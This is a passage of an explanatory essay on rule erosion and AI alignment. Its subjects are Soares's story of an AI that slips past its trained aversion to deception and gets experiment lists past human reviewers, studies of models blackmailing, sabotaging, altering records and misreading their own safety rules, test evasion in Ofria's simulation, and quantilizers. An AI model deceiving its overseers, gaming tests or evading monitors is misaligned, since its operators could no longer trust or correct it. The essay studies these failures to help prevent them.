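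*Absolutist AI* (2023) takes the opposing view. It argues that because we may not know an advanced AI's goals, we should build one that would refuse certain means whatever its goals are. It came out before D'Alessandro's published paper and isn't a reply to it, but the extinction example gives it some support. An AI that has to persuade people can fail, and people may notice what it is doing and stop it, which they may have no chance to do if it is willing to kill them. The constraint excludes the fastest way to end humanity, though it doesn't guarantee that humanity survives.

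How much protection a rule provides depends on what counts as breaking it. D'Alessandro notes that it's hard to draw a line between skilled persuasion and manipulation, especially for an AI that is convincing enough not to need lies. In an online discussion, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI would be prone to "rules-lawyering" and added that how such an agent acts doesn't depend only on how the rules are stated. An AI with a narrow concept of coercion could starve people of resources and sincerely believe that it had kept every rule.

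### Whose failure is erosion?

A rule can be eroded only if somebody adopted it for the sake of an outcome. Nozick's ban on killing isn't meant to reduce the number of murders, so it hasn't failed if A refuses to kill B and W then kills three people. Problems start when we write a rule as a side constraint but value it for its results, such as quiet streets or less plastic.

The agent is at fault only if it understood the purpose and had some duty to serve it. The house seller knew what the buyer wanted to find out. Chicago's grocers may have known why the city banned thin bags, but it is less clear that they owed the city anything beyond obeying the law. The van planner had no data on complaints, so it makes little sense to blame it. A coding agent that knows why its employer blocked a download is more like the seller, because it is supposed to work for the employer.

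If a better description of the forbidden acts would have solved the problem, the wording is at fault. Congress could fill the gaps in the law on structuring by adding more kinds of report, but Oregon's stricter limit on bag thickness only led to thicker bags. When substitutes keep appearing after each correction, the more likely mistake is using a rule about acts to address a concern about outcomes. D'Alessandro's AI is the clearest example, since nobody could list every lawful way to cause human extinction.

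That decision can still be reasonable, because a town can see whether a van is on Mill Street but may be unable to predict how many complaints a new route will cause. It may do best to ban vans from one street at a time and accept that rerouted vans will undo some of the benefit, as long as it keeps counting complaints as well as vans.

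## Training a system to avoid certain thoughts

A ban on Mill Street applies only once the planner has a route to check. We could try to step in earlier by training a system never to think of the substitute. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this can fail in the same way as a ban on actions.

Soares was answering researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that developers could just train an AI not to be deceptive. Two difficulties with this were already well known. Developers may be unable to recognize the beginnings of deceptive reasoning inside a model, in which case they can train only against deceptive output. If they train against whatever their tools identify as deceptive reasoning, the model may learn to reason in ways the tools can't read. Soares sets both difficulties aside and imagines an AI whose training worked, so that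 it detects the first steps of a deceptive thought and shuts the thought down.

### A laboratory that responds slowly

The AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends lists of experiments to a laboratory run by people. Very long lists cause delays because the operators stop to review them, and often reject them. The AI doesn't know this because its developers kept the rejected lists out of its memory, following older research on how to interrupt an AI without teaching it to resist. It also can't work out the reason for the delays, because its training blocks thoughts about human review, which are an early step toward deceiving the reviewers.

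The AI estimates from the delays it does remember that a very long list has more than a 1 percent chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. Its developers also trained it to avoid accidents on that scale, so it looks for a way to prevent the delay.

| What the AI does | Does the trained aversion stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| Notices that long lists lead to long delays | No, because this is only a pattern in timing |
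| Treats the delay as a problem to solve | No, because it treats every engineering problem this way |
| Looks for the cause and gets close to the subject of human review | Yes, every time |
| Notices that its reasoning has stalled and tries to restart it | No, because stalled reasoning is normally a fault |
| Restates the situation as an abstract problem and solves that | No, because the aversion has never had to recognize deception in this form |

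When the AI applies the abstract solution to the laboratory, its lists get past the operators with less scrutiny. None of the steps is deceptive by itself, and we would want a capable AI to be able to take all of them. Developers could try to extend the aversion to abstract problems, but Soares thinks this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

The AI then compares the abstract solution with its original reasoning and finds that it had all the knowledge it needed from the start. It concludes that its thinking malfunctions on certain topics and sets out to fix it. Like the agents in the restricted computers, it sees a prohibition as an obstacle. A trained aversion comes with no explanation, so the AI has little reason to treat it differently from any other fault.

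Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific. He argues that an AI has to organize its thinking somehow, and that any set of methods flexible enough to design the bacterium will have a weakness of this kind. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked why the "nearest unblocked-by-flinches strategy" would involve translation into an abstract problem instead of something more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question and left it open. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that other thoughts replace the blocked ones, whether or not they resemble them.

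### Why deceiving stays useful

Soares's key premise is that the usefulness of deceiving people is "a fact about the world rather than the AI". Suppose a company forbids its staff to think about avoiding tax but asks them to find the cheapest country for a new office. They add up the costs in each country and choose one with very low taxes. Nobody had a forbidden thought, but the company still avoids the tax, because anyone who compared the costs would have found the saving.

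The general argument has four steps:

1. Deceiving its operators would help the system reach some of its goals.
2. The system has general methods for finding whatever helps, such as simplifying a problem or restating it.
3. Training can block thoughts that look deceptive, but it can't block the general methods without crippling the system.
4. As the system improves, it combines these methods in new ways, and some combinations reach the advantage without passing through a blocked thought.

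The fourth step is the least certain, because we can't infer from the others how soon a search would find such a combination. Blocking most routes to the advantage protects us well from a weak system but much less from one with far more computing power, as with the patches in the van example.

Soares adds that early success in training is weak evidence, because the system may know only the direct routes at that stage. There may also never be a crude version of the dangerous combination for training to catch. The system practices each method on harmless problems, so the methods already work well when it first combines them in a way that deceives someone.

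*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) describes a real case that involved no deceptive thoughts. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause replication during the test and resume it afterward. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication in the main environment and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

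In Ofria's case, evolution searched over many generations, whereas Soares's AI has to search within its own reasoning. Soares argues that an AI that keeps trying new strategies until one succeeds is also running this kind of search, and that a monitor looking for deceptive thoughts wouldn't detect it.

### No price for deceiving

The developers of the AI in the story may have used penalties during training, but the result works as a filter. The AI drops any thought it recognizes as deceptive, whatever the thought would achieve, so it never weighs the benefits of deceiving the operators against the harms. A rule about thoughts can therefore erode without any such weighing, as the ban on Mill Street did. The story is invented, so it shows only that this is possible in principle.

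The AI also isn't trying to evade a rule. Ratzlaf knew about the bank reports and wanted to avoid them, but this AI doesn't know that anyone reviews its lists. A rule that depends on purpose, like the law on structuring, wouldn't cover what it does. It also doesn't tell anyone anything false, unlike the bank assistant, which invented excuses.

Stakes affect the AI in the story differently from how they would affect a penalty planner. The AI tries the abstract method partly because a 200-year lockup would be so bad that using extra computing power seems justified. Higher stakes make it search harder, which makes it more likely to find a substitute. So raising the stakes for a planner with a strict filter will never make it break the rule, but it may make the planner get around the rule more often.

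Soares sees at least two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, much as the van company could count complaints against a route. Or they could make sure the AI never combines its methods to deceive, which would require a very detailed understanding of how it thinks. Soares imagines an allowlist of subjects the AI may think about, with a large staff reviewing each new way it finds to generalize.

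### Fear of a hot stove

In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the AI in Soares's example was bound to go wrong because it applied its intelligence to the bacterium and none to being honest. An AI that also wanted to be honest would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find and fix them.

Another commenter asked how, concretely, punishing deception could produce such a desire. Byrnes compared it to touching a hot stove. The pain makes the thought of touching the stove unpleasant. The aversion then spreads to whatever you expect to lead to touching it, including the thought of wanting to, and wanting not to touch it becomes appealing.

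If an aversion to deception spread like this, a smarter AI could be safer. It would think of more roundabout ways to deceive people, but it would also recognize more of them as deception. In Soares's story, the AI's search improves but its aversion doesn't change after training.

The other commenter replied that a stove is easy to recognize, but deception takes many forms and depends on context. Trainers would have to punish the simple signs of deception they could specify, which would give the AI a set of separate flinches. To learn what the flinches had in common, the AI would have to investigate them, as the AI in the story does, and it might then decide to get around them. The commenter also thought it easier to train an AI toward a concrete goal, such as an invention, than away from a large, ill-defined category of behavior.

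Byrnes saw no reason why the invention had to win. Each goal gets in the way of the other, and an agent can keep both. In a simple version of his example, an agent puts a share x of its effort into inventing and the rest into honesty, and it values the result at

log x + log(1 − x).

This is highest when x is one half and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the agent has no reason to give up either goal. But an agent that weighs honesty against an invention may still sometimes deceive people. The example also doesn't show that training would produce such an agent, and Byrnes said he didn't know of a procedure that definitely would.

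He also pointed out that if punishment makes deception unpleasant to think about, it makes checking whether a plan is deceptive unpleasant too, just as people often avoid asking how their own plans might fail. Soares's AI has an extreme version of this problem because it can't think about its reviewers, and so can't ask whether it is misleading them. A commenter suggested that an AI could examine each plan from several angles and ask whether it was deceptive, however it had arrived at the plan. That check might have caught the new lists before they went to the laboratory, but Soares's AI can't perform it.

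In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes returned to the question of how desires carry over to new situations. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if he lets it put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye. He would accept. Days later, it offers his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

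An AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behavior could commit larger and larger violations, since each one that escapes notice is rewarded. Byrnes thinks people differ because we learn compassion from being around other people, and this learning pauses when nobody is there, so we don't unlearn it when we could hurt someone far away and get away with it. He has no neat way to build this into an AI. An AI whose desires keep adjusting to its rewards learns to exploit mistakes in those rewards, but if its desires stop adjusting, it has to apply old ones to situations unlike any in its training.

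### How far trained aversions spread

Experiments with language models now suggest that the commenter was right about training on behavior alone, and that Byrnes's account is more accurate when training also teaches reasons.

For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of examples. They then placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved.

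| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals of very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of refusing nearly the same temptation removed only a third of the misbehavior. Aversion alone hardly generalized, even to situations very similar to the training examples. Training on advice worked far better, although the examples were ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained this way also had the best overall score on a broader test of misaligned behavior.

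Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the ones it was trained on.

We can't attribute the whole improvement to reasons. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. This rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways at once. Without it, training on the advice left misbehavior at 19 percent. The "reasons" are also explanations addressed to the user, so the study doesn't show what the model was thinking.

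Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The same conversations had different effects because the models had learned different reasons for the preferences.

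This weakens the commenter's objection. A language model can learn the idea of deception from text before anyone trains its behavior, so it doesn't have to piece the idea together from separate learned aversions. It still has to act on the idea, though, and the documents alone had less effect than the documents and conversations together.

Li and colleagues also tested something closer to erosion, which they call policy misuse. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. The researchers compared three versions of the same five rules, and made the version with subrules and the version with explanations equally long.

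| Version of the rules | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Adding subrules, which is much like patching, helped. Explaining the purpose of the rules helped more, probably because it made them harder to reinterpret.

Narrow training can also have broad, unwanted effects on a model's behavior. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers on about 20 percent of unrelated tasks, up from zero. This result doesn't show whether an aversion to deception would spread as far.

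Researchers have also found new misconduct since the progress on blackmail. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript in simulated workplaces. These behaviors may have replaced the behavior that developers trained away, or models may have been capable of them all along and nobody had looked.

None of this directly tests Soares's argument. A model in the blackmail scenario can recognize blackmail when it considers it, whereas the AI in Soares's argument never recognizes its plan as deception. A closer test would use a long task in which ordinary problem-solving leads to a result that misleads someone. Researchers could give this task to a model trained only to refuse deception and to one that had also learned why deception is wrong, and see whether the second notices the problem before it acts.

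## Searching less hard: choosing at random among good plans

A maximizer always takes the best plan it finds, so in the van example, extra computing power made it almost certain to choose a substitute. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better plans. MIRI announced the design in *New paper* (2015).

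A quantilizer needs a score for each plan, a fraction q, and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as people who do the same job, would choose each plan. Suppose we collect 10,000 routes that human dispatchers planned for the vans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 sorts them by the minutes they save, keeps the best 100, and draws one of those at random. With q = 1, it copies the dispatchers. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the routes that dispatchers sometimes use.

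### A limit on expected harm

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans below the cutoff get Q(a) = 0. The plans above it had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (A plan that straddles the cutoff gains less.) For every plan, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm the plan does, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

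Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the dispatchers'. So when q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the dispatchers'.

Suppose that 1 ordinary route in 10,000 defeats the purpose of the ban on Mill Street. If that route saves the most time, a maximizer takes it every time. A quantilizer's risk of taking it depends on q.

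| q | Routes kept out of 10,000 | Highest chance of choosing the bad route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% |

The derivation doesn't depend on the ban, so the town doesn't have to reword it, and nobody has to know which route is the bad one. More computing power may help the quantilizer rank the routes more accurately, but it can't raise any route's chance above D(a)/q. The quantilizer also limits the combined chance of all the rare substitutes, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a patch removes only the ones it describes.

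We could also discard the very top of the list, for instance by dropping the best route and drawing from the next 99. According to a reply under *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), this is fine for a single choice if most of the danger comes from plans with extremely high scores and a very good plan is enough.

### When the bad plan is an ordinary one

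The limit helps only if bad plans are rare in the base distribution. Suppose that after the ban, 3 dispatchers in 10 would send their vans down the lane behind the school. The formula then caps the lane's probability at 0.3/0.01 = 30, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. If the lane is the fastest permitted route, it fills the whole top 1 percent and the quantilizer always chooses it.

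People use substitutes like this all the time. A quantilizer that copied Chicago's stores during the bag ban would have offered paper and thick plastic bags. Quantilizers help more against plans that hardly anyone would choose, such as MIRI's example of an AI that is told to reduce cancer and does so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness.

The limit also applies to good plans. If 1 plan in a million would lead to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. A smaller q would raise that chance, but it would also loosen the limit on harm by the same factor.

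### Hidden benefits

The proof assumed that harm is never negative. Suppose one of the 10,000 routes does 1,000 units of harm, another does 1,000 units of good, and the rest do neither. The good one might be a long detour to take a sick driver to the hospital. The dispatchers' expected harm is zero, so the formula would seem to limit the quantilizer's expected harm to zero too. But the detour saves no time, so it isn't among the best 100 routes. If the harmful route is, the quantilizer's expected harm is 10.

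Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out what remains of the guarantee. If the dispatchers' expected hidden harm is at most k, and no plan has a hidden benefit above c, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

If hidden benefits and harms both have no limit, only an exact copy of the base distribution has any guarantee.

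Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. Carey approximated the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human runs. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize that score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

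The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at what Carey actually wanted in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and on pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey nevertheless writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

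### Many choices in a row

A 1 percent risk on one morning becomes a 63 percent risk over 100 mornings if the quantilizer draws a new route each morning. The dispatchers' own risk over the same period is about 1 percent.

Schemes with several steps are worse, because limiting each step separately doesn't protect against the whole scheme. Suppose a harmful scheme takes three steps, and a dispatcher would take each with probability 1 in 100, independently of the others. Dispatchers would then complete the scheme once in a million times. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws separately at each step may take all three with certainty, if each one scores well at the time.

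Drawing once from complete three-step plans brings the limit back to 1 in 10,000, but it lowers performance. A worker whose 100 decisions are each in the top 1 percent is far better than a worker who is in the top 1 percent overall. The chance of an ordinary worker making 100 such decisions is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a quantilizer over complete plans will practically never find a plan that good.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, extends quantilizers to sequences of choices and gives an efficient algorithm for computing what to do. So computation isn't the main difficulty, at least in problems small enough to write out in full.

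### Reasons to search harder

A planner that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI replies that building a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

That was easier to believe in 2015. Many people now hand their work to AI agents, so a base distribution that copied them would include delegation as a normal action. A quantilizer could then hand the route to an agent that searches as hard as it can, and the harm from that agent's choices would already count as part of ordinary behavior.

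People who run a quantilizer also have a reason to lower q, because that raises its score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in general is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens an agent's planning on all tasks, including harmless ones.

### Copying a trusted person

Nobody can write down the base distribution for a complicated job. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, discusses the natural alternative, which is to train a model to imitate people. But the guarantee is then relative to the model's distribution instead of the people's. Suppose dispatchers would choose some disastrous route once in a billion times, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may then choose that route 1 time in 100.

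Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a highly capable imitator would make this kind of mistake systematically. They studied a relative of quantilization that developers of language models were using at the time. Developers train the model for reward but hold it close to a base model, which only predicts text. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*,

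KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π is the trained model and β the base model. It is the average evidence, per action, that the trained model and not the base model was acting. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

A quantilizer never exceeds log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. The reverse doesn't hold, because KL limits an average and a quantilizer limits every plan. Take the route with a base probability of p = 0.0001 and raise its probability to s. The cost is

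s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)),

which reaches 4.6 nats at s ≈ 0.57. So a planner with the same KL budget could take the bad route 57 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the quantilizer.

Cohen and colleagues add that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person, even when the imitator is close to the person. Suppose the person never does X, while the imitator and the trained agent each do it one time in a thousand. The agent matches the imitator exactly, and the imitator is very close to the person by the measure that training can check. Yet KL(agent‖person) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does X and the person never does.

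Their main theorem shows where the imitator's mistakes come from. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives more weight to short ones. Suppose the town is about to open its first tunnel. One explanation is that the dispatchers plan sensibly, and another is that they plan sensibly until a tunnel opens and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. No tunnel has opened yet, so both explanations fit the data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can then switch to the second pattern when the tunnel opens, for a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, no matter how long it continues.

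More data barely helps, because simple things keep happening for the first time. A tight enough budget would still prevent the switch, but it would also rule out many useful departures from what people do.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on Mixtral, an older open language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral itself played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each departure from the base model. Like the penalty planner, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with enough reward. Raising the penalty to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all.

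They replaced the penalty with a strict budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because once both sides are silent, the base model also predicts more silence. The same happened with 10 nats, but less completely.

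| Comparison | Judged the better teacher |
| --- | --- |
| 10-nat agent against the base model | Base model, 84.7% of the time |
| 20-nat agent against the base model | Base model, 88.7% of the time |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% of the time |

GPT-3.5 did the judging. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show any behavior that the base model would show once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers in the training data repeatedly responded to a student's remarks with silence, so the base model probably overestimated how often people do this.

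With the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Developers who watch only that average could miss the change in behavior.

The experiment supports part of the theory. Silence is simple, and the agent easily steered the base model into it. But the theorem also relies on high-reward behavior being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. The result may also explain why keeping the model close to its starting point barely reduced the number of loopholes it found in SocioHack, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

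Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every plausible explanation of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give the lane 5, 2 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, an agent held close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they couldn't test it.

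### Limited search in current systems

Theoretical work from 2026 treats optimization pressure as adjustable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example with four outcomes, in which a pressure of 1 makes the two highest-scoring outcomes more likely and a pressure of 10 makes only the highest-scoring one more likely. For any score below the maximum, enough pressure makes the planner nearly certain to exceed it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer with an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless people specify the goal in astronomical detail. It also proves that a sufficiently constrained agent can use the same goal to improve on the status quo.

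A developer still has to find the right setting. *MONA* (2025) lists quantilization as an alternative to its own method, with the shortcoming that it is difficult to judge what is "good enough". MONA instead trains the agent only on near-term results and an overseer's approval, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a trick that succeeds much later. This has prevented some multi-step cheating by language models. It wouldn't keep the vans out of the lane, because sending them there takes only one step.

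How to train a quantilizer is also unsettled. One of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs called this an open problem in a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something people could build.

For single answers, though, a common technique comes close to a quantilizer without special training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks the best. An answer *a* can win only if it is among the N draws, so the chance of picking it is at most N × D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes how performance can fall as N grows, because the selection increasingly favors answers that exploit flaws in the scoring model. According to *Best-of-Tails*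 (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), more cautious methods often hold back the exploration needed to find very good answers.
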